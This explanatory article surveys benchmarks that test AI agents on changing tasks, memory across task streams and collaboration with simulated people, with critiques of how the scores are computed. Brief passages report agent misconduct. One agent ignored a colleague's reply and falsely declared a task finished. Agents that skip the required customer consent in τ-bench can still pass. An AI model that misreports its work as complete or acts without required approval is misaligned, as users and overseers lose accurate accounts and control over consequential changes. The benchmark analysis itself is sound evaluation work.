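Gaia2 has seven groups of scenarios, called splits, set in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, chat, shopping and so on. Five of the splits have 160 scenarios each, written separately. The other two, Noise and Agent2Agent, alter a set of 160 scenarios taken from the first five. Froger and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Yang and colleagues list scores for several newer ones:

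| Split | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 (high effort) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Carry out many actions in the right order, such as updating the ages of certain contacts | 69.2% | 79.4% |
| Search | Combine information from several apps | 79.6% | 96.2% |
| Ambiguity | Ask for clarification when a request is unclear or impossible | 51.9% | 46.9% |
| Adaptability | Revise its work after an event, such as a friend proposing a different viewing time | 40.4% | 55.0% |
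| Time | Act on schedule, such as ordering a cab if nobody replies within three minutes | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Noise | Work despite random tool errors and irrelevant events | 35.4% | Not listed |
| Agent2Agent | Direct other agents that control the apps | 17.9% | Not listed |

The Execution and Adaptability splits contain different tasks, so the 29-point gap between GPT-5's scores on them (69.2 and 40.4 percent) does not measure the loss due to change. Nobody knows how GPT-5 would have done on the Adaptability tasks if nothing had changed. It might have scored 45 percent if they are harder than the Execution tasks, or 90 percent if they are easier. For the same reason, dividing 40.4 by 69.2 does not give the share of static successes retained.

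Comparing how models rank on the two splits is more useful. Caciolai and colleagues counted a scenario as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In their tests, GPT-5.4 beat the much smaller Gemma 4 31B on Execution, 81.2 to 67.5 percent, but Gemma was slightly ahead on Adaptability, 63.1 to 58.8 percent. Gemma's small lead could be luck, but the loss of GPT-5.4's 14-point advantage suggests that the Adaptability tasks require something that Execution doesn't measure well. That could be skill at handling change or something else about the tasks.

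Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results in the same tests, with 88.1 percent on Execution and 75.6 percent on Adaptability. These scores are higher than GPT-5.5's partly because the agents had three chances. Caciolai and colleagues give Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.2 percent on Execution, while Yang and colleagues list 78.6 percent. The first figure is lower despite the extra chances, so something else, such as the scaffold or the grader, must explain the difference. Readers can't measure progress by combining rows from the two tables.

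Overall scores can also mislead when they average different sets of splits. Froger and colleagues report an overall score of 42.1 percent for GPT-5, averaged over seven splits, while GPT-5.5's overall score of 56.4 percent averages only five. On the same five splits, GPT-5 averages 48.2 percent, so the improvement is about 8 points, not 14.

The Noise split is closer to a twin, since it adds disturbances to existing scenarios and keeps their goals. GPT-5 scored 35.4 percent with noise, against an average of 48.2 percent on the five main splits. This suggests a drop of about 13 points, but only if the 160 scenarios behind the Noise split are as hard as the full set. An exact comparison would use the same 160 scenarios without noise. Even that comparison would measure how well an agent tolerates tool errors and spam, not whether it changes its plan when a client's needs change.

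Froger and colleagues ran the same Time split scenarios with and without counting thinking time as simulated time. When thinking time no longer counted, the success rate rose from 0.0 to 34.4 percent for GPT-5 at high effort and from 8.1 to 26.7 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 therefore retained none of its successes when thinking time counted, and Sonnet retained at most about 30 percent.

The results at different levels of effort are consistent with this. As GPT-5 went from minimal to low to high effort, its Execution score rose from 31.9 to 52.7 to 69.2 percent, but its Time score fell from 5.2 to 2.3 to 0.0 percent because the extra thinking made it act too late. The comparison isolates the effect of delay, but it doesn't measure how well an agent responds to an event once it has enough time. GPT-5 still failed almost two-thirds of the timed tasks when its thinking time didn't count.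 Some of those failures may be due to the scaffold, which could carry out only one action at a time, while some tasks required several at once.

### A whole workday as one task

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) combines these demands in a simulated nine-hour workday. The benchmark has 56 companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a cross-department project, parts of which only the colleagues can complete. New events arrive during the day, so the agent has to change its priorities without forgetting what it has already started. Programs check the business results, the timing and whether the agent did anything forbidden.

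A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6 percent) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4 percent), while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20 percent. The standard error of the difference between the top two is about 9 points if their results are independent, so Fable's 14-point lead could be luck. Comparing the models day by day might give a clearer answer.

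As with any completion rate, the score depends on the number of requirements. If each day had 20 independent duties, an agent would need to complete 98.2 percent of them to solve 69.6 percent of the days, and one that completed 92.3 percent would solve only 20 percent. An agent with a low score may therefore still complete most of its duties, although an employer may have good reason to worry about one missed duty in every 13.

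The score combines adaptation with following procedures, coordinating with colleagues and remembering commitments, so it can't show which of these caused a failure. A designer could compare each day with a static twin that has the same initial duties but no new events. The twin would involve less work, though, so an agent could do better on it just by having fewer chances to make a mistake. The designer could allow for this by comparing the two versions only on the initial duties, updating any requirement that an event had changed, and scoring the new duties separately. If an agent completes the initial duties in the static version but drops some of them when new requests arrive, the interruptions are a likely cause.

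## Scoring adaptation from one task to the next

The coffee wholesaler needs a sales report every month, so an agent that copes well with an interruption in March may still do badly over a year. Suppose the agent has written several reports and saved notes on how the wholesaler works. Head office then decides to count a sale when the order is delivered instead of when it is placed, and the charting tool is updated. The next report now depends on how well the agent copes with the changed tool, uses earlier lessons that still hold (such as where to find the order workbooks), and drops the old rule about when a sale counts.

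Most benchmarks reset the agent after each task. This keeps the tasks independent, and designers can still test how the agent handles a changed tool, because even an agent with no memory may struggle with the new version. But these benchmarks can't measure the other two abilities, reusing earlier findings and dropping outdated rules. An agent with no memory has to search for the workbooks again every month, and it never learned the old rule that it would need to drop.

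### Changed tools

*MCPEvol-Bench*, published in July 2026, tests how agents cope when tools change. Its tools come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. Across 515 such servers, developers had modified or dropped 54.6 percent of the original tools by the latest version.

The researchers selected 123 servers with 1,272 tools, and a language model wrote 201 tasks that use several tools each. Claude Opus 4.5 then edited the servers' code in rounds, applying one of 11 kinds of mutation per round:

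| Level | Mutations |
|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool, replace one, remove one, or add one and adjust the descriptions of related tools |
| Parameter (an input to a tool) | Add optional inputs, change the constraints on inputs, remove inputs, or change inputs and the tool's description together |
| Description | Reword the description of the tool, of its inputs, or of both |

Twelve models attempted the tasks on the original servers and again after three and five rounds of mutation. A language model graded how well they fulfilled each task, from 1 to 10:

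| Model | Original | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Nine of the 12 models lost ground. The three that didn't had all started at 5.05 or lower, so they had less to lose.

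In one case, a small edit to a tool description lowered the agent's score. The user wanted morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai added to a travel plan. With the original tools, the agent entered the two city names in the ticket tool, got every train between them and earned full marks. The mutated description still allowed names but included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up codes, searched for trains between only one station in each city, and scored 5.

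The old method should still have worked, since the mutations were meant to preserve what the tools could already do. Consistent with this, planning and reasoning errors among the three leading models each rose by about 35 percent, while badly formed tool calls hardly increased. The agents could operate the new tools but planned worse with them. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points and rewording a tool's description by 0.81, while removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13. These figures are rough, because the researchers divided a drop equally among the mutations when several affected the same server.

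The losses may overstate how hard it is to adapt. The researchers wrote and checked the tasks on the original servers, which favours those versions. They also tried 50 real older versions of the servers, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.56 on the current versions to 6.63. Since these versions predate the current ones, some of the loss may come from using any version other than the one the tasks were written for. Writing half the tasks on the mutated servers would help check this.

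Each agent also started without having used the original tools, so *MCPEvol-Bench* mostly measures how sensitive agents are to the design of their tools. A memory of the last successful booking might have prevented the railway mistake. Adding a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on the most altered servers from 6.24 to 6.71, but a module that makes the agent reflect on its work raised it almost as much, to 6.60. Without scores for the same modules on the original servers, we can't tell whether they help agents adapt to altered tools or do better on tasks in general.

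### Learning, and lessons that stop being true

ReScopeBench, the benchmark in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (November 2026), lets agents keep what they learn. It has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as a cinema's booking system. In each application, the agent works through a stream of 16, 24 or 32 tasks and can save notes about where things are and which rules apply. Between tasks, one to three changes make some of those notes wrong. Nobody announces the changes, but the agent can discover them with its tools. There are 26 in total:

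| Kind of change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 11 | A clinic changes which follow-up appointments must be in person |
| Structure | 4 | A delivery folder gets a new identifier |
| Resource | 4 | A railway cancels some trains and runs replacements |
| Permission | 3 | New users take over the authority to correct records |
| Tool path | 2 | Some course registrations now need a place in a queue first |
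| Mixed | 2 | Parcels move to other rooms and the handling rules change |

Each model works through every stream twice. In one run it keeps its notes and can search its history, and in the other the software clears both after each task. Both runs start every task with a new conversation, so the difference between the runs comes from what the agent saved.

The agent's lookups also draw on a limited budget. In one clinical-records task, it has 17 units to make four corrections. Each correction uses 2 units and each lookup uses 5, which leaves room for only one lookup if the agent is to make all four corrections. Four models all had the necessary facts in their notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on their notes and made all four corrections for 8 units. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro checked one doubtful record first and also made all four. GPT-5.4 checked three records and had enough left for only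 one correction. Tight budgets make memory more valuable, so the size of memory's benefit depends partly on how tight the designers made the budget.

| Model | Memory cleared | Memory kept | First task after a change, memory kept | Required updates in notes after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |
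| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9% |

Memory roughly tripled the scores of the first four models, but the models did much worse just after a change. The agents were good at keeping lessons but slow to correct them. In 487 cases where an agent's notes had been right before the change, the notes contained 21 percent of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 65 percent after the fourth. Facts that were still true stayed in the notes about 90 percent of the time.

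Some of that delay is unavoidable, because an agent can't record a folder's new identifier before it has a reason to look there. In the file-delivery application, agents had seen the new version of 118 out of 122 facts by the fourth task, but only 92 were correct in their notes. Of the remaining 26, they had never recorded 12 properly, and had recorded the other 14 but later lost them. One model saved the new identifiers in one file and left the old ones in another.

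The benefit of memory fell by about 36 points after both structure and tool-path changes. By the fourth task, it had almost fully recovered after structure changes but was still 8.7 points short after the two tool-path changes.

### A simulated first day at work

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents Trainee-Bench, which puts the agent in the role of a new intern. Software uses 181 templates for office tasks to generate versions with different names, files and figures. The benchmark combines these into 50 scenarios of two to six tasks with deadlines. It tests scheduling with interruptions such as meetings, where the agent may receive another assignment. It tests exploration by withholding necessary information, which the agent must find in documents or get from simulated colleagues.

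GLM-5 completed 45 percent of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash completed 35 percent. Gemini's success rate fell from 50 percent in scenarios with two tasks to 36 percent in those with six, but Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 showed no clear trend. Each scenario size has only about ten scenarios, so the evidence that a larger workload lowers success rates is weak.

Exploration looks like a more serious problem. GPT-4o passed 70 percent of the checkpoints in time-management tasks but 34 percent in tasks that required it to find hidden information. When Fu and colleagues gave it increasingly explicit hints on a set of hard tasks, its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. It could do much of the work once it was told what to look for, although the hints also simplified the planning.

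To test learning, Fu and colleagues had agents repeat the same types of task on a second day with different details. After the first day, the agents were told which checkpoints they had missed and wrote down lessons. GPT-4o's score then fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. Both did worse on easy tasks and slightly better on hard ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that agents that had made few mistakes wrote few lessons, and that those lessons misled them. That is plausible, but they report no second-day run with the agents' memory wiped, so the second day's easy tasks may have been harder.

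### A scoring procedure

A designer can avoid this problem by running every stream twice, once with memory kept and once with it wiped, and plotting success by each task's position in the stream. The wipe has to remove everything the agent has learned, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points out that an agent can learn by updating what its software stores, the model's weights, or both. Loading the same starting files for each task in both runs also helps, so that an old mistake in a workbook isn't counted as an effect of memory.

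If K_t is the success rate at position t with memory kept and W_t the rate with memory wiped, the benefit of memory is

B_t = K_t − W_t.

Suppose many copies of an agent each write ten reports for the coffee wholesaler, and the rule about when a sale counts changes just before report 6:

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory kept (%) | 40 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 35 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
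| Memory wiped (%) | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Benefit (points) | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | −20 | −5 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

With memory kept, the agent scores the same on reports 2 and 3, but report 3 is harder, so the benefit has grown. Three numbers summarise the rest:

- The gain before the change is the average benefit over the last two reports before it, which is 40 points.
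- The loss at the change is that gain minus the benefit on report 6, or 40 − (−20) = 60 points.
- The recovery time is three reports, because the benefit falls short of 40 on reports 6, 7 and 8 and is back on report 9.

Over all ten reports, the agent averages 60.5 percent with memory and 40 percent without. A buyer who saw only those averages would not know that memory made reports 6 and 7 worse. The designer also needs to report the loss alongside the gain, because an agent that learns nothing will show no loss. With real data the benefit will rarely return to exactly 40, so the designer should set a threshold for recovery in advance, such as 90 percent of the earlier gain on two tasks in a row.

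To test whether the old notes slow down relearning, the software can wipe the memory once, just before report 6, in another run. If the new rule is as easy to learn as the old one, the benefits on reports 6 to 10 would be 0, 20, 30, 40 and 40, a total of 130 points. The total with the old notes is 75, so keeping them would have lowered the benefit by 55 points, or about half a report. In practice the notes also contain facts that are still true, so wiping everything could easily lower the total instead.

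Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, use a similar comparison but divide the average benefit by the room for improvement:

gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without).

For the wholesaler, this is 20.5/60, or 34 percent. The score is then split between the first task under each set of conditions and the tasks that follow. The first tasks, reports 1 and 6, contribute −3 of the 34 points, and the other reports contribute 37, after rounding. An agent with these scores learns quickly while conditions are stable but carries little of what it learned over to new conditions, which is roughly what Asawa and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

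One of their tests has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, which changes halfway through. For example, a new column with updated prices appears while the old column remains, so an agent's old query still runs without an error but returns the wrong price.

Success rates based only on final answers can miss how much memory speeds up an agent's work. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. Agents that kept their memory were ahead by an average of 24.0 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline.

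### Task order and the number of streams

What an agent learns depends on which tasks come first. If the wholesaler's simplest report comes first, the agent may save a rule that fails on the next one. The designer should therefore use several orders and repeat each one in both the kept and wiped runs. The designer should shuffle tasks only between changes, so that each change stays in place. Asawa and colleagues run most of their systems five times per test, in different orders where the test allows it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) includes another useful control, in which the memory software receives the same past runs all at once, grouped by task type, or in batches over time.

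A fixed order also makes scores after later changes hard to interpret. In ReScopeBench's streams with three changes, the average score over the four tasks after each change rose from 68.6 after the first change to 70.5 after the second and 72.5 after the third. Agents may have become better at handling change, or the later tasks may have been easier for an experienced agent. Placing the same change at different positions in the stream would help separate these explanations.

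Tasks within a stream are not independent, because one wrong note can spoil several of them. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) accounts for this by resampling whole groups of linked tasks to calculate confidence intervals. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of streams than to the number of tasks.

The loss at a change needs the most data, since each stream provides only one result at that position. With success rates of 20 and 40 percent on report 6, the standard error of the benefit over n independent pairs of streams is

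√((0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60) / n).

ReScopeBench has 18 pairs per model, one for each application. With that many pairs, the standard error of the measured benefit is 15 points, so a result of −20 could be luck. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 160 pairs. Partial scores reduce the noise, as does averaging over 20 models, but small differences between two models on the first task after a change mean little.

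Measured gains depend partly on chance. When Qin and colleagues ran their comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, the gains in search efficiency varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the average gain of 6.1 points they report for that model. Averaging over nine families of tasks should remove some of this variation, but the models with small gains still need more runs.

### The model or its memory software

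An agent's notes pass through software that decides what to save and what to show the model later. To separate the two, a designer can test several models with the same memory software and several kinds of memory software with the same model. Asawa and colleagues' results include a small grid of this kind:

| Memory software | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
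| Notepad that the model updates | 7.8% | 18.2% | 9.4% |

The figures are gains as a share of the room for improvement. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet learned more from their full history than from a notepad, while Gemini's two results are too close to tell which worked better. With Mem0, a program that extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones, GPT-5.4 gained 20.2 percent. GPT-5.4's gain therefore ranged from 7.8 to 20.2 percent without any change to the model.

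Whether memory helps can even depend on the choice of software. In 120 hands of poker against opponents whose style changed, Sonnet won about 202 fewer big blinds (the game's basic bet) with a notepad than without memory. With its full history, it won about 23 more than without memory, a gain small enough to be luck.

The software that manages an agent's memory can also make the model look unable to discard outdated facts. Mishra and Mishra tested GPT-4.1 mini on tasks in which a fact, such as a customer's address, had changed since the agent first learned it. With software that searched past records, the agent succeeded on 35 to 70 percent of the tasks, depending on the type of work. With software that overwrote the old fact, it succeeded on 75 to 100 percent. The search often returned the old and new values together, with nothing to indicate which was newer.

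Even when the search results included the latest value, as they did in 55 of those tasks, the agent acted on it in only 30. The designer should check whether the current fact is in the notes, whether the software passed it to the model, and whether the model used it. If the fact never reached the model, a different memory program may fix the problem, but if the model received the fact and didn't use it, the buyer may need a different model.

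ReScopeBench runs all 20 models with the same memory software, which makes them easier to compare, but the results depend on that software. With memory kept, GPT-5.4 scored 15, far below the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B at 62, although GPT-5.4 was among the best models on the unaltered tools in *MCPEvol-Bench*. GPT-5.4 may be poor at this kind of work or poorly matched to the memory software. Running it with a second memory program would be an easy way to find out.

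## Testing collaboration with simulated people

Self-contained tasks can't show whether an agent asks for what it needs. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), for example, draws on the workflows of customers of the automation company Zapier, but each task is a single instruction, and the agent then works without talking to anyone. To test whether an agent can work with a person, a benchmark must give it someone to talk to, usually a simulated user.

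Benchmarks use simulated people mainly to save money and time. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that its simulated customer costs about 6 cents per task, and that one pass through all 279 tasks costs about $40 including the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) expected real participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks of the same kind. At that rate, running all 279 tasks four times with real people would take about 175 hours for each agent tested.

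A simulated customer can also start afresh with each agent, whereas a person remembers a task they have done before. The designer writes down what the simulated person knows, and so knows which facts an agent could get only by asking.

### Building a simulated person

A simulated sales manager for the coffee wholesaler would need five parts:

| Part | Invented entry for the March report |
|---|---|
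| Persona | Busy, friendly, writes short messages |
| Goal | A report to take to the bank on Friday |
| Private facts | A disputed order doesn't count; the bank wants a comparison with March last year |
| Permitted actions | Answer messages, comment on the draft, give or refuse approval |
| Rules for speaking | Answer only what the agent asks; stop when the report is ready |

τ²-bench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to play the customer. Its written instructions list what the customer knows and what the customer doesn't know, such as a flight number, because the model might otherwise invent it. The model must reveal information gradually and act only when the agent asks it to.

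Some customers also have a persona. One is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with everyday phone functions, and another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the customer had no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so leaving out the persona also affects the results.

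### Colleagues who hold part of the answer

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) contains 175 tasks set in a simulated software company with its own code repository, file store, project tracker and chat application. The agent can message 17 simulated colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The instructions are meant to be clear enough that the agent never has to ask the requester for clarification, but it may need facts that only a colleague has.

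In one task, the agent fills in part of a US tax form and must ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. Correct answers on the form earn 5 points, and contacting the finance director earns 3. Scoring the contact separately helps distinguish an agent that asked from one that guessed correctly. In another task, the agent asked a colleague, Alex, a sensible question. Alex told it to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next, but the agent ignored the answer and declared the task finished.

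Xu and colleagues conclude from low scores on tasks involving the chat application that language models lack communication skills, but their figures for the two best models hardly support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 29 percent of the 79 chat tasks and, by subtraction, 24 percent of the other 96. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 29 percent and 31 percent. These models are long out of date, but the problem with the inference remains, because a task that includes a conversation can be hard for some other reason. A designer therefore needs a version of the same task without the conversation.

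### A customer who talks, and a customer who acts

*τ-bench* (2024) has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a simulated customer wants, for example, to return a purchase or change a flight. The customer can only talk to the agent, which looks up records, follows the company's policy and makes the changes. The agent passes if the final database is correct and it has told the customer everything the task requires.

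The retail policy requires the agent to list the details of any order change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. But the grading covers only the database and the required information, so an agent that makes the right change without waiting for the "yes" still passes.

τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has a simulated phone that the agent can't touch. In one of them, the phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent has to work out both faults from the customer's replies and talk the customer through fixing them, while the customer's software updates the phone after each step.

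Barres and colleagues also ran these tasks without a customer. The agent received a written summary of the problem and operated the phone itself. With the customer, the success rate was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 lower for o4-mini. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from working through another person, although the written summary also saves the agent from having to find out what is wrong.

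Some of the gap may be the simulated customer's fault. Two annotators reviewed each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer:

| Tasks | Conversations with any customer error | Conversations with an error that ruled out success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

If these rates are typical, a perfect agent would score about 88 percent on the retail tasks. Barres and colleagues say the simulated customer makes fewer errors in telecom because it can read the phone's status instead of relying on its instructions alone. That is plausible for errors overall, which occurred in 8 of 50 telecom conversations and 20 of 50 retail ones. But there were only three ruinous errors in telecom and six in retail, so that difference could be due to chance.

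An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on the τ-bench retail tasks and changed only the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. Published scores don't all use the same customer model. *MAD-OPD* (2026), for example, reports τ²-bench results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer, on a release with more than 75 repaired tasks. Readers can't compare those results directly with scores from the original set-up.

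### Working on the same document

People who write a report together often don't take turns the way the two sides do in customer service. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of collaboration. The person and the agent share a text editor and, for some tasks, a data notebook or a library of papers. Either can edit the work or send a message at any time. The software notifies the agent when the shared work changes, and the agent can then act, write to the person or wait.

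The three tasks are planning a trip, writing the "related work" section of a research paper and analysing tables of data. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o plays the person and has hidden information, such as a budget limit or the headings the section should have. At each point it can answer a question, give feedback, work on the task itself, do nothing or end the session.

Shao and colleagues measure the outcome by the delivery rate, which is the share of sessions that produce a result within 30 steps, and by the quality of the delivered results on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure the process by asking real users how satisfied they were and by calculating how evenly the two sides shared the initiative:

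H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is each side's share of the messages that direct the work. H is 1 if the shares are equal and 0 if one side does all the directing. With a split of three to one, it is 0.81.

They compared collaborative agents with autonomous agents that used the same model but couldn't send messages. These are the results for GPT-4o, with its best collaborative design. The last column multiplies delivery by quality, which counts an undelivered result as zero:

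| Task | Agent | Delivered | Quality if delivered | Quality over all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Autonomous | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.52 |
| | Collaborative | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.49 |
| Related work | Autonomous | 96.0% | 0.583 | 0.56 |
| | Collaborative | 97.0% | 0.658 | 0.64 |
| Data analysis | Autonomous | 99.1% | 0.408 | 0.40 |
| | Collaborative | 89.1% | 0.434 | 0.39 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that collaboration improves the work that gets delivered, and their quality scores support this. But across all sessions, not just those that delivered work, GPT-4o gained only on the related-work task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gained on travel planning, where its score rose from 0.57 to 0.64, but not on data analysis. Many sessions failed because the agent ignored messages or repeated its own actions until it ran out of steps.

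The real-user condition looks much better. Ninety-nine people worked with the same GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each task, and every session produced a result. Afterwards they compared it with what the autonomous agent had produced from their first request:

| | Travel planning | Related work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the joint result | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| 95% confidence interval | 76–96% | 53–79% | 62–86% |
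| Satisfaction with the process (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| Initiative balance, H | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The people judging the joint results may have favoured them because they had helped to make them. They had also given the collaborative agent information that the autonomous one lacked. The comparison therefore shows that human contributions help the agent, but not whether the person would have done better alone. Testing that requires a controlled comparison with real people. People were happiest with data analysis, where the agent wrote and ran most of the code and they mainly posed new questions, so an even balance of initiative isn't a goal in itself.

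Sessions with real and simulated people were more alike in the types of errors that occurred. The researchers labelled the errors in 150 sessions of each kind. Communication failures were the most common in both, appearing in 65 percent of the real sessions and 80 percent of the simulated ones, and the rank correlation between the frequencies of error types in the two conditions was 0.80. But agents overlooked the limits of their tools or resources in 28 percent of real sessions and only 13 percent of simulated ones, so a developer who tested only with the simulated person would underestimate that problem.

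### Scoring questions, effort and decisions

The outcome alone doesn't show whether an agent is good to work with. A designer can also score whether the agent asks when information is missing, as Gaia2's Ambiguity split does. Other possible measures are whether the agent's questions are useful, how much effort they take to answer, and whether the agent leaves the person to make the decisions reserved for them.

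The private facts make the first two measurable. A question is useful if its answer could change the work and the agent couldn't have found that answer in its files. Effort is harder to measure with a simulated person, who never gets tired, so the designer has to assign an amount of effort to each answer. Real users can report their effort directly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people rate whether an agent asked too few or too many questions, and how much effort answering took.

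Suppose the request for a March report "like last time" leaves 12 details unclear. The February report and the reporting rules settle ten of them. Only the manager knows the other two, that the disputed order doesn't count and that the bank wants a comparison with last year. Each answer takes the manager two minutes, and each missing fact takes 15 minutes to notice and correct later. Four agents might do as follows:

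| | Asks everything | Asks nothing | Asks two needless questions | Asks the two useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Missing facts obtained | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Useful questions | 2 of 12 | None asked | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Minutes answering | 24 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Minutes correcting | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Manager's total | 24 | 30 | 34 | 4 |

A benchmark that rewards questions would rank the first agent highest, and one that penalises them would rank the second above the first. Both agents waste most of half an hour of the manager's time. The last two agents ask the same number of questions, but one takes up 30 more minutes of the manager's time. Counting messages instead of questions is no better, since the first agent could put all 12 questions in one email.

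The benchmark should also include a version of the task whose brief contains the two missing facts. An agent has no need to ask questions in this version, so one that always asks two will do worse.

Approval needs a separate score. If nobody may send the report to the bank without the manager's consent, a request for approval shouldn't count as a useless question, even though it doesn't fill a gap in the agent's information. Asking isn't enough, because the agent might send the report before the manager replies or change a figure after the manager has approved the draft. The verifier should check that the manager approved the version the agent sent, and a violation should reduce the score to zero, as in Harness-Bench.

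### How simulated people differ from real ones

A simulated manager will usually answer an agent's twelfth question as politely as the first. Zhou and colleagues measured how simulated people differ from real ones by replacing the simulated customer in τ-bench with real people. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer, with three people for each of the 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

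The people wrote shorter and blunter messages than the models did. These are the shares of customer messages with each feature:

| Feature | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers are typically more patient, more cooperative and clearer than real ones, and each of these differences makes the agent's job easier. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only those, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number and finished in three turns, while the person took eight. When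 an agent pulled up the wrong flight booking in another task, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to do.

The agent's success rate was 63.6 percent with people and as high as 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models produced a higher rate than people did. Four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate people produced lower rates, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models were bad at following the role. The real gap may be larger, because Zhou's team discarded sessions in which participants had played the customer poorly.

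Sounding human and producing human results turn out to be different things. To compare results, the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between the success rates with simulated and real customers:

gap = Σ w_b · |S_b − H_b|,

where w_b is the share of tasks at difficulty b, and S_b and H_b are the success rates with simulated and real customers. The gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, whose conversational style was among the least human, and 17.2 points for the newer GPT-5.1. Separate groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points. By this measure, then, GPT-4o was almost as good a stand-in for people as another group of people, in spite of its manners.

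Asking the model to act more human doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had somewhat better results when they told the model to be less polite, which reduced the gap for the groups of people it had represented worst.

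The study used 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people, and participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded in 45.2 percent of conversations with Americans. It succeeded with these people 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with a simulated customer 60 percent of the time.

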